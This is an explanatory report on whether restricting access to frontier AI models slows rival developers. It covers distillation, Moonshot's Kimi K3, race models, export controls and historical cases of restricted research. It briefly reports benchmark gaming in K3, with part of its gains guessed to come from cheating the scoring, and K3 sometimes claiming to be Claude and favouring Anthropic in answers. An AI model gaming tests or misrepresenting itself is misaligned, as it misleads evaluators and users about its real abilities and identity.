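Alibaba is one of those large companies, and Anthropic has since attributed more exchanges to it than to the other three combined. Large companies may need distillation less than the independent ones do, but they apparently still find it useful. But Chinese developers also seem to be finding other data. Lambert has heard of an emerging data industry in China, and a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and another committee (2026) found that American firms were helping to supply data for training Chinese models. Both sources would remain available even if a frontier model were withheld from customers.

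### What explains Kimi K3?

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, 2026. It came close to the best public American models on several benchmarks, which started a new argument about how much Moonshot had copied. Gavin Leech, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, guessed what had contributed to its unusually large benchmark gains.

| Contribution to K3's outsized benchmark gains | Leech's guess |
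|---|---|
| Tuning for the benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning for common uses, and shallow generalization | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in the scoring | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| New methods that Western frontier models didn't already have | 10% |
| Gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

The 15% figure does not by itself show that distillation contributed little. Leech guesses that 65% of the gains come from the first three rows of the table, which mostly make a model look better than it is. Without those rows, distillation accounts for 15 of the remaining 35 points, or 43%. The table also covers only the gains that seemed too large, not everything K3 can do.

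Leech attributes only 3 of the 15 points to imitating Claude's answers. The other 12 come from using frontier models as judges, either to grade training data that Moonshot had produced or to pick out its own model's best attempts. A follower could probably replace a model it uses as a judge more easily than one it imitates, since an older model can often recognize a good answer that it couldn't have written. If Leech is right, Moonshot would have lost only part of the 15% without access to the newest Claude.

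Other evidence also suggests that Moonshot used Claude. One user found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. Researchers who asked K3 about an AI investment bubble found that, like Claude, it rated a crash as less likely when the question involved investing in Anthropic. These findings suggest that K3 learned from text Claude wrote, but they don't show how much that text improved K3. Some of that text could also have come from the open internet, which has plenty of Claude's writing.

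Mowshowitz thinks the distillation was probably largely from Fable 5, but the dates make older Claude models seem more likely as the main source. Because of the government's order in June, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out. MiniMax's quick switch shows a developer can start using a new model almost immediately, but K3's developer had little time to train on Fable 5's answers and test the result.

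Some users also found K3 worse at finding security flaws than they expected from how well it writes code. One explanation is that Fable refuses such requests, so Moonshot had no good answers to copy. If that is right, the safeguards on public models already limit which skills other developers can copy from them. But Moonshot may have left security problems out of its training data, or K3 may be weak at hard reasoning in general.

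Anthropic says that its Chinese rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, but Lambert thinks distillation made at most a relatively small contribution to K3. He thinks Moonshot is good at building models in the same way as the leading American companies. According to The Information, the head of the benchmarking company Arena also said that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that copying is a poor explanation for most of China's advances, because researchers there publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. Still, excellent researchers can also copy, and the number of papers doesn't show how well Chinese models would do without American ones.

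Governments have no better estimates of how much distillation has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

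The timing of China's progress doesn't settle whether distillation caused it either. By SCSP's reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. The US agencies date industrial-scale distillation from only a few months before the end of that period. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the alleged distillation continued. Distillation may have kept the lead from growing more, but these figures give no reason to think it caused the earlier catch-up.

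*America First*, an essay in the newsletter mtslive, argues that China's progress depends on America's, but admits that its evidence is mostly a few interesting tweets. It proposes measuring how much of each non-American model derives from the public abilities of American models. One way would be to train two copies of a non-American model, one with and one without American models' answers, and compare them. Non-American developers could run this experiment, but they have little reason to publish the result.

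### What the leaders get back

Leading developers also learn from outsiders. Lambert gives the example of attention, the method a language model uses to relate each word to earlier ones. Ordinary attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the model compares every new word with all the words before it. In late 2024 researchers published Gated Delta Networks, an alternative that builds on an earlier design called Mamba and reduces the computation by keeping a running summary. Academics did much of the work on these ideas. Moonshot developed a related version for K3, Alibaba adopted a similar one, and the American company Nvidia uses a closely related design in its Nemotron models.

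Moonshot says that K3's new architecture and better training data make it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into ability. Any developer can read about the architecture. We don't know whether Anthropic or OpenAI has adopted it because neither publishes such details, though Epoch AI says the big companies still follow the academic literature. Leech guessed that Western frontier models already had equivalents of several of K3's techniques, including its new form of attention. If so, their developers would have lost little without Moonshot's paper, though they may have got some of the same ideas from academics.

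American companies also use Chinese models directly. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its Composer 2 model by giving Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 a lot of further training, and Willison quotes Moonshot's congratulations. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes this as one of several recent cases. Starting from a released model helps companies that can't afford to train a large one from scratch. Frontier developers gain much less because they have better models of their own to start from.

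Developers also learn from their customers, and restricting who can be a customer stops this immediately. Howard argues that the more people use a company's AI services, the more data it has for improving its models. Lambert thinks Chinese developers first opened their models partly to get adoption and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. A few hundred vetted partners can report faults too, but they use a model for fewer things than the public does.

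Some of what users find has little to do with capability. The Amazon researchers' report in June, for example, led Anthropic to make Fable 5 harder to misuse but no more capable. A developer that kept its model internal would lose many such reports, but its own staff could still help improve the model's abilities, since they use it all day for the work where improvement matters most.

### What the frontier would lose if followers slowed down

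Nobody has measured how much of a leading developer's software progress comes from methods that followers publish. If it is a tenth, and a restriction halves the rate at which followers publish them, the leader's software progress would be 5% slower. Greenblatt estimates that software accounts for two thirds of AI progress, so the leader's overall progress would be about 3% slower. The 5% loss is smaller than the 12% gain in software progress from moving all of the customers' chips to research in the earlier example. If followers supplied half of the leader's new methods, the loss would be 25%, about twice the gain. That seems unlikely, because Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with the most notable advances, including modern language models based on the transformer design and reasoning models.

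This also means that each leader probably learns more from the other leaders than from followers. A restriction that kept OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from learning from one another could therefore slow frontier development more than one that excluded only Chinese developers.

### Would followers slow down with the leader?

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. People who think Chinese developers would find the same methods alone expect them to continue at nearly the same speed and take the lead. The present speed of Chinese progress can't tell us who is right, as a simple model shows:

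follower's speed = speed it would have alone + k × capability gap

The last term is what the follower gains from the leader. It grows with the gap, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. The constant k measures how easily the follower can copy.

Suppose the leader gains 12 index points a year and a follower stays 6 points behind, so it also gains 12 a year. On its own, the follower might gain only 6 points a year, or it might gain 10. An outsider can't tell which until something changes.

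Now suppose a government slows the leader to 9 points a year. The follower that depends heavily on copying also slows, to about 10 points a year after the first year and closer to 9 later, and its gap with the leader shrinks from 6 points to 3. The more independent follower never drops below 10 points a year, and it catches up with the leader after a little more than three years.

The AI Futures Project's estimates imply that Chinese developers would progress at one to two thirds of the American speed without new American models. If that is right, a modest American slowdown would eventually slow both countries about equally, though this would take a few years and America would lose part of its lead. If America slowed to below the speed China could manage alone, China would eventually get ahead. Mowshowitz thinks that even if America paused, it would be expensive and take a while for Chinese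 developers to switch from fast following to setting the pace.

The history of R1 and K3 fits a follower between the two in the example. DeepSeek and Moonshot developed useful methods of their own, so they can do more than copy. But OpenAI introduced reasoning models first, and catching up costs less than finding the next major method, partly because the leader has already shown which expensive ideas work.

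A developer can keep a frontier model from customers without slowing its own research. If Anthropic withheld its best models but continued its research, Chinese developers would have less to distill, but the algorithms and weights they might steal would keep improving. The restriction might barely affect a state that could break into Anthropic's computers.

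## Whether fewer competitors means slower progress

A follower that loses access to the best models may eventually stop being a serious competitor. People disagree about how that would affect the remaining developers. Some expect them to slow down because nobody would be about to overtake them. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios in June that laboratories had constantly leapfrogged each other, and that this pressure had helped drive AI's rapid progress. Others expect the remaining developers to speed up because chips and researchers now spread across many companies would end up in a few.

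Both could be right, since one is about how hard developers try and the other is about what they have to work with. Nobody has measured either effect for frontier AI, so the arguments rely on economic models and evidence from other industries.

### A race between teams

The best-known model of an AI race is about safety, but it also has implications for speed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

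Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A team keeps cutting precautions until the extra risk outweighs the better chance of winning. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, they all settle on this level:

s = µ / (e × n)

If the result is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them. They take more when µ is higher, because skill then matters more to the outcome and a team gains less by taking risks.

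The other formulas in the paper give the following risks of disaster for µ = 2 and an enmity of 1. The numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger here because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a close rival takes risks to stay ahead. More teams are generally more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ, which measures how much skill matters, is above about 3.8.

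The model does not include time, so this comparison assumes that a higher winning score means an earlier finish. In the first row of the table, going from two teams to five raises the winner's average score from 0.33 to 1.27. About two thirds of the increase comes from dropping precautions. The rest comes from luck, since the best of five random capabilities is usually higher than the best of two. Removing competitors could therefore slow progress even if nobody felt pressure to hurry, because fewer teams would be trying different things.

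However, the model can't show whether pooling resources speeds up research, because a team in the model becomes no more capable when it absorbs another. It also assumes a single race that ends when someone wins, whereas frontier developers release one AI system after another and can lose and regain the lead. The assumption fits better if the first developer to automate AI research gains a lead that nobody can close.

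### Competition in ordinary markets

Most companies compete with no fixed end point. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by profit margins, assuming that thinner margins mean fiercer competition.

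Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, a pattern known as an inverted U. Innovation peaked in industries with a profit margin of about 5%. According to the fitted curve, an industry with a 10% margin would innovate 36% less than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin 44% less.

Innovation can also affect competition, for example when a successful inventor drives its rivals out of business. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as the Thatcher government's privatizations and the European single market. They found a similar curve.

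Their explanation involves two companies that are either level or one step apart. Fierce competition leaves level companies with little profit, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. But it also discourages a company that is behind, because catching up would only bring it into a fierce contest. In the model, each company chooses a research rate, which is its chance of making an advance in a given period:

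level company: r = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

company behind: √(h² + r² + 2π) − h − r

Here π is the profit of a company that is ahead, Δ is the strength of competition, from 0.5 to 1, and h is how quickly a company that is behind catches up by copying alone. With π = 0.5 and h = 0.3, as competition goes from weakest to strongest, the research rate of a company level with its rival rises from 0.47 to 0.74, while that of a company behind falls from 0.38 to 0.24. Overall innovation rises by about 2% and then falls by nearly as much, so the curve is quite flat in this example.

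An access restriction that makes copying harder would lower h. In this model, if h falls from 0.3 to 0.1 at a middling level of competition, overall innovation falls by about 6%. Companies that are level with each other work harder because a lead lasts longer, but the industry also spends more time with one company ahead, and that leader does no research until its rival catches up. The leader stops because the model assumes it can never get more than one step ahead. That assumption doesn't fit frontier AI, where leaders keep training new models whether or not followers have caught up.

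It is also hard to place frontier AI on the curve. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3% of its revenue, which suggests extremely fierce competition. But it lost money mainly because it spent so much on future models. In the first half of the year, its paying customers paid almost seven times the cost of the computing power used to serve them, a sign of weak competition. We therefore can't use the curve to tell whether AI would advance faster with more competitors or with fewer.

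More usefully, the study also found that industries whose companies were technologically close innovated more at every level of competition and responded more strongly to changes in it. The leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, so most of the competitive pressure on each probably comes from the others. If so, excluding developers further behind would remove little of that pressure, while a restriction that left one American company far ahead of the rest would remove much more.

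### One Western project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, examines the extreme case, in which all Western frontier developers merge into one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Forethought expects combining the developers' computing power to speed up work, but lists several things that could slow it down. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects might produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to hold the project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

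Forethought doesn't estimate which effects are larger, but Greenblatt's labor-and-compute formula gives a rough idea. If three equal developers merged, the new project would have three times the research compute of each, and its software progress would be 3^0.45, or 1.64, times as fast. Bureaucracy would cancel the gain only if it slowed staff to about 41% of their previous speed. If staff worked at half speed, software progress would still be 12% faster than at each original developer. This leaves out the larger final training runs that a merger would allow, but also the ideas that would be lost by having one developer instead of three.

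A merger might also relieve less of the pressure to race than you would expect. Forethought points out that teams could still race each other inside a single project. And governments could reduce racing between separate companies by regulating them instead of merging them.

The effect on racing with China is even less clear. A larger lead gives the United States less reason to hurry, so speeding up now could let it slow down later, when the risks are greatest. But China might respond by merging its own developers. If the United States created the project to beat China, American leaders might also find it politically hard to slow down, even with a large lead.

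Forethought doubts the view that the cost of training will eventually force developers to merge anyway. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

An access restriction doesn't pool chips or staff by itself, because excluded companies keep theirs. But it could help the leaders hire those companies' staff if researchers wanted to work with models they couldn't use anywhere else. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang writes that American laboratories use their high revenue to attract talented engineers. Many come from China for the salaries, computing power and colleagues. A rule based on nationality, like the June order, would make it harder to recruit foreign researchers.

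Policies that slow the leaders could have a similar effect. In Allyn (2026), *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, critics warn that a slowdown could consolidate frontier labs' power just as many others are trying to catch up.

### Would rivals hurry more if they could see less?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected to the June interventions over their possible effect on the race with China. He wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to say America would win by being pro-innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Others quoted by Axios disagreed about the government's role. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, called the government's involvement "super important" as long as it found the right balance.

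The GPT-5.6 request limited customers' access but let OpenAI's research continue. Axios's comment that American laboratories could face a speed limit that Chinese ones do not is therefore misleading about that request. Sacks's worry makes more sense if such interventions become frequent. Customers who can't count on getting American models could switch to Chinese ones, and their payments would help fund Chinese laboratories. Use of open Chinese models had already surged in the weeks before, although Axios linked this to customers' efforts to cut costs.

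Keeping models hidden might also make rivals hurry. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, argues that the lag between internal and public models "heats up the AI arms race unnecessarily", and, like Patel, would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research. A rival that can't see the leader's best model may overestimate it. In the Second World War, the United States hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

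But a visible model can provoke rivals too. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that developers will hide their progress partly because they fear that competitors would race harder to catch up. A release can also help other developers' research. *Beware delaying public deployment* favors early release but calls this plausibly its biggest downside, because it both speeds up AI and shrinks the leader's lead.

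Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, offer a way to think about when visibility helps. They extend the model by Armstrong and colleagues to races in which the weaker side can get lucky:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and m measures how decisive it is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% if m is 20. If the states learn each other's capabilities, they may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and drop their precautions. On average, public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins, which helps explain why openness looks so dangerous in their model.

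This suggests that hiding AI models could affect different rivals differently. Anthropic and OpenAI are close, so they might hurry if they could see each other's internal models clearly. China is further behind, and America might relax if it could see exactly how far, though the same information might not reassure the Chinese government. This reasoning also comes from models of risk, which apply to speed only to the extent that states go faster by cutting precautions.

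Hostility between rivals can also affect how much risk they take. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk if they are mildly hostile but raises it if they are very hostile. If that is right, a leader could make a very hostile laggard more reckless by shutting it out. *The IAEA Solution* models the opposite policy, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology.

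### What chip export controls have done

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, long enough for China to have responded. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total computing power at 77% and China's at 12%. Some of that difference would exist without the controls, since American companies have more money to spend on chips.

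A country short of chips may still be able to make one excellent model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares China to a manufacturer with fewer production lines than its competitor. Such a manufacturer can still make a flagship product, but it makes less of everything, at a higher cost, and has less room to try new things. RAND likewise expects the shortage to limit how many approaches Chinese developers can test and how widely they can deploy their models.

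CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that how many chips each country has matters less than whether China can gather enough of them in one place. It judged that China had access to enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, and possibly to carry out runs several times larger. But if current trends continue, training a single frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030. Export controls might therefore have little effect on China's best models for years and a large effect later.

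It isn't yet clear how much the controls have slowed China. The think tank CNAS (2025) expected the gap in AI capability to widen as the controls took hold. By SCSP's figures, the American lead shrank sharply until January 2025 and then partly recovered. The recovery fits CNAS's argument, but the earlier decline also happened under the controls.

A shrinking lead doesn't show that the controls failed, however, because China might have caught up faster without them. If the controls halved Chinese developers' research compute, those developers would make about 73% of the software progress they would have made otherwise, according to Greenblatt's formula. The halving is an assumption, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls. Even with slower progress of their own, Chinese developers could still gain on American developers by copying them.

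The controls also give China more reason to make its own chips, although its government was already subsidizing chipmakers before 2022. According to the AI Futures Project, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is trying to replace what China used to get from TSMC in Taiwan, but its process yields fewer working chips, and they perform worse. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands has built. The group expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and China to be relying partly on smuggling. It also thinks China may be able to make significant numbers of its own chips if America keeps enforcing its rules only moderately well.

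Anthropic wants tighter controls. It describes one scenario for 2028 in which the United States closes the loopholes and keeps its advantage, and another in which it doesn't and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it would benefit from the controls.

China would probably find it easier to replace a restricted model than a restricted chip. DeepSeek released a rival to OpenAI's o1 within months, while SMIC has spent years trying to match TSMC. An excluded country can train its own models on the chips it already has, even if those models are somewhat worse than the restricted ones. To replace the chips, it needs factories and machines that may take a decade to develop. Restricting models alone would therefore probably slow China less than restricting chips has.

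### Could America slow down and stay ahead?

In an October 2026 piece for Forethought, Parrack argued that American developers might be able to slow down without falling behind if they have far more chips. He assumes that slowing frontier research would be good for safety. He proposes running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power it uses, while continuing to deploy AI widely.

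Parrack thinks the real American advantage is a nine-to-one lead in computing power, which would take China years to close, rather than a research lead of a few months. Wang puts the ratio at about seven to one and the research lead at six to nine months. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, so its research might go about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar figure, 1.76. The American laboratory could give up its research lead and still match the Chinese laboratory's speed with less than a third of its own computing power. Or it could use twice as much computing power for research as the Chinese laboratory, keep pulling ahead, and use the rest for safety and security.

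The United States would also have plenty of computing power left to serve customers. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and uses half of it for research, while the United States has 9 units. If one American laboratory matched China's half unit, the United States would have 8.5 units left to deploy AI, 17 times as many as China. If three laboratories each matched it, the United States would still have 15 times as many.

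Parrack also suggests that slowing down might delay development little or not at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. This goes against the assumption in racing models that taking fewer precautions always puts a developer ahead. He adds that a research lead is worth little if China can steal the model, so the United States could use a slowdown to improve security at its laboratories.

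He considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States couldn't. An American company with a quarter of the country's 9 units would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China. But if the government capped the company's research at 15% of its computing power, as Larsen and Dean propose, and a pooled Chinese project used 64% of China's for research, the company would have only about half as much for research as the Chinese project. By Greenblatt's formula, its software progress would be about 75% as fast. It seems the United States could slow down moderately without losing its lead even if China pools its chips, but it might fall behind under a cap this strict.

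Another objection is that export controls could fail. If China tripled its computing power, a pooled Chinese project would have 3 units, more than that American company's 2.25 units even before any cap. Parrack's argument therefore depends on the controls more than it might seem.

His last objection is that America could lose its lead by accident. With a lead of only six to nine months, its government would have to notice quickly if it had slowed development too much. It can test the models Chinese developers release, but if those developers kept their best models for internal use, China could pull ahead before anyone outside knew.

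These risks are one reason others want China to slow down too. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) says that if the United States slows down, it needs to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* concludes that any deliberate slowdown must be collective, with a way for companies and countries to verify compliance. As of July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this.

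In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so he wants the United States to be ready to threaten to severely restrict trade if China refuses a mutual slowdown. Parrack's plan could begin without such a deal, but it is meant to keep America ahead indefinitely, which Salib expects China to refuse. China would then have a strong reason to keep building its own chips.

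## Evidence from other fields where access was restricted

Nobody has run an experiment that restricts access to frontier models at random, and there are too few models for a good one. But companies, governments and wars have cut off access to thousands of genes, laboratory mice, patents and scientific papers while similar ones stayed open. Economists have used these cases to estimate how much the restrictions reduced later research.

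### Genes and mice under private control

In 1998 a new company called Celera set out to sequence the human genome within three years, competing with the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The public project put each gene online within 24 hours of sequencing it. Celera released a draft genome in 2001, but for up to two years it kept control of the genes that the public project hadn't yet sequenced. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for it, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a license.

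Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled with 2,851 that were open from the start.

| By 2009 | Celera's genes | Open genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a suspected link to a disease or other trait | 40% | 56% |
| Genes with a well-established link | 5% | 7% |
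| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Part of this difference arose because the public project had targeted medically important genes first, which left Celera with less promising ones. Accounting for the number of papers already published on each gene shrank the difference to what Williams summarizes as 20% to 30%. The individual estimates range from 12% for publications to 35% for suspected links.

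Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that publications on a gene rose in the first year after Celera lost control of it and stayed higher. The most useful comparison for AI is between 1,047 of Celera's genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 and 635 that it sequenced in 2003. The order seems to have had little to do with how promising the genes were. Scientists were soon publishing at about the same rate on both groups, but for years they knew less about the genes that Celera had controlled for longer. The data fit a simple rule that each additional year of control left research on a gene a year further behind, permanently.

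In AI Impacts' terms, that is a delay with no overhang. Scientists didn't publish a backlog of findings when the control ended, or work faster afterwards to make up for lost time. If the same pattern held for AI, the nine weeks in which the public couldn't use a model like Mythos Preview would have delayed outsiders' work with it by about nine weeks.

Celera may not have slowed genetics overall, for two reasons. First, scientists who avoided its genes may have worked on other genes instead, and surveys of biomedical researchers suggest that some do change projects when they can't get what they need. The loss to the whole field would then be smaller than 20% to 30%. Second, Celera might never have sequenced anything without the prospect of charging for it. After the company announced its plans, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit the competition.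 So Celera may have sped up the field by competing with the public project, even though it slowed work on the genes it controlled.

A second study, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), examines what happened when a restriction ended by agreement. DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice for research: Cre-lox, which switches off a gene in chosen tissues, and Onco, which makes mice prone to cancer. Even academics needed a license, and DuPont wanted a share of the revenue from anything they later developed. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health got DuPont to let non-profit researchers use the mice under a simple license. Knock-out mice, made by a third method, had been freely available all along, so the study uses them for comparison. Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the article that introduced it, so citations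 roughly measure how much research each mouse led to.

According to Aghion's lecture on the study, *Économie de la science* (2016), the agreements increased annual citations by about 30%. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% in the next three. Williams, citing an early version of the study, gives a range of 20% to 40%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because only 130 of the 2,171 mice in the sample were Cre-lox or Onco mice.

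Most of the additional research came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited a particular mouse before rose by 38%, while those by previous users rose by 14%, an increase that could be due to chance. Articles citing the mice and introducing new keywords also became more common, but those with only familiar keywords did not. The license had mostly kept out researchers with different ideas about how to use the mice.

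Murray and colleagues also found that the agreements didn't lead scientists to create fewer new engineered mice. That seems to count against Joseph Schumpeter's argument, which Bostrom discussed, that inventors invest less when others can freely use their discoveries. But many of the scientists were academics who didn't depend on selling the mice, and the agreements covered only non-profit research. A frontier developer that pays for its chips out of sales would lose more if others could freely use its discoveries.

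### Scientists cut off by the First World War

A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard's library before the First World War, and about 500 days in 1917. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies and kept them out of most international conferences for several years. The boycott officially ended in 1926.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that after World War I began, the share of citations to recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85%. Scientists kept citing that camp's prewar work, so the drop probably happened because they hadn't seen its new papers, not because they refused to cite them.

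To find out how this affected scientists' own research, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on the other side's best work with fields that hadn't. Before the war, for example, 32% of the frontier research that American biochemists cited came from the opposing camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. Using data on 8,734 scientists, the study estimates that biochemists' output fell by 33% relative to biologists'. Physicists in Italy relied on the other side even more, and their output fell by an estimated 55% relative to scientists who cited frontier research only from home.

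The war could have reduced scientists' output in other ways, such as by taking away their students. But Iaria and colleagues still found the effect when they left out chemists, many of whom were working on weapons, and when they adjusted for how many people each country lost. They also found it when they compared scientists in the same field and camp, such as biologists in the United States and Britain.

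Losing access to the very best research did the most damage. The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers, ranked by later citations, as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also lost the most. Losing only a leader's newest model may similarly hurt a follower that can still use the older ones, given how quickly MiniMax switched its distillation to a new Claude model.

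But scientists can learn from a paper what its authors did, while a model's answers reveal little about how its developer trained it. The war also cut off both sides, and each had been producing some of the world's best science. That is closer to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer learning anything from one another than to Anthropic shutting out a Chinese follower. By 1930, the output of scientists who had relied on research from the opposing camp still hadn't recovered relative to that of their colleagues, so a long separation between leading AI developers could have effects that outlast it.

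### Patents that governments closed and opened

Celera and DuPont restricted access because it was profitable. During the Second World War, the US government imposed restrictions on inventors against their will, as it did on Anthropic in June 2026. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies more than 11,000 secrecy orders that the US patent office issued on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. The orders covered about one in 25 patent applications filed during the war. An inventor who received one couldn't get a patent on the invention and faced up to two years in prison for disclosing it without permission. The government lifted most of the orders at the end of November 1945.

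Companies that had received many orders moved their patenting into other fields and were still patenting less in the affected fields in 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a while. The effect was stronger for companies that weren't doing war research for the government, and weaker for large companies.

Later inventors also built less on patents that had been secret for a long time. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which draws on an earlier draft of the study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. A patent from 1945 was usually secret for only a few months, while one from 1940 could have been secret for five years. So the 15% compares short secrecy with long secrecy and doesn't measure the full effect of secrecy.

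The orders did keep the inventions from spreading. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or publications until after the war.

A secrecy order, much like a government ban on selling an AI model, let a company use its invention but not earn anything from customers. If frontier developers responded like the wartime companies, they would put their money into something else. But a developer can use a model it can't sell to build a better one, while a company can rarely do much with a new radar component it can't sell. The wartime results therefore probably overstate how much a sales ban would discourage AI research, at least while the developer has money. They may also overstate the effect on wartime research, since a company that stops applying for patents may still be inventing.

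Gross left out the Manhattan Project because its patents were very different from the other patents in the study and mostly stayed secret after the war. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it removes the case most like a secret project to build very powerful AI.

In 1956 the government did the reverse and required the telephone company Bell, as part of an antitrust settlement, to license all its existing patents for free, including many from its research laboratory. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger and colleagues compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other companies. The settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Bell could still keep competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, so its free telephone patents were of little use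 to them.

### Does secrecy weaken those who keep the secret?

The studies of genes, mice and patents mostly concern what outsiders lose. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy also harms the side that practices it, and that open societies will therefore end up with better technology than secretive ones.

Outside experts can't point out the flaws in a secret project or suggest a better approach. Insiders can't ask them to settle technical disputes either, so the side that wins tends to be the one with more power or the one whose answer embarrasses the leadership least. These problems are tolerable in a project that makes small improvements to existing technology. But if an ambitious project is likely to start in the wrong direction, the people working on it may not find out in time. Kantrowitz also expected secrecy to protect waste and corruption,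 which would then spread to an organization's later projects.

He thought this damage took time, because scientists used to working in the open can keep their good habits through a few years of secrecy, especially in an emergency. They also gain the advantage of surprise. He could explain the success of the Manhattan Project this way. On this view, secrecy helps in a short race but becomes harmful if the race goes on for long.

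Kantrowitz gave few examples, and critics have found several that seem to contradict him. Private companies usually develop products in secret without collapsing. The US National Security Agency has worked in secret for decades, and it probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important way of breaking codes, years before academics did. Critics accept that secrecy has drawbacks but doubt that they keep growing. If the drawbacks stay about the same from year to year, an organization can keep its secrets indefinitely as long as the benefits outweigh them.

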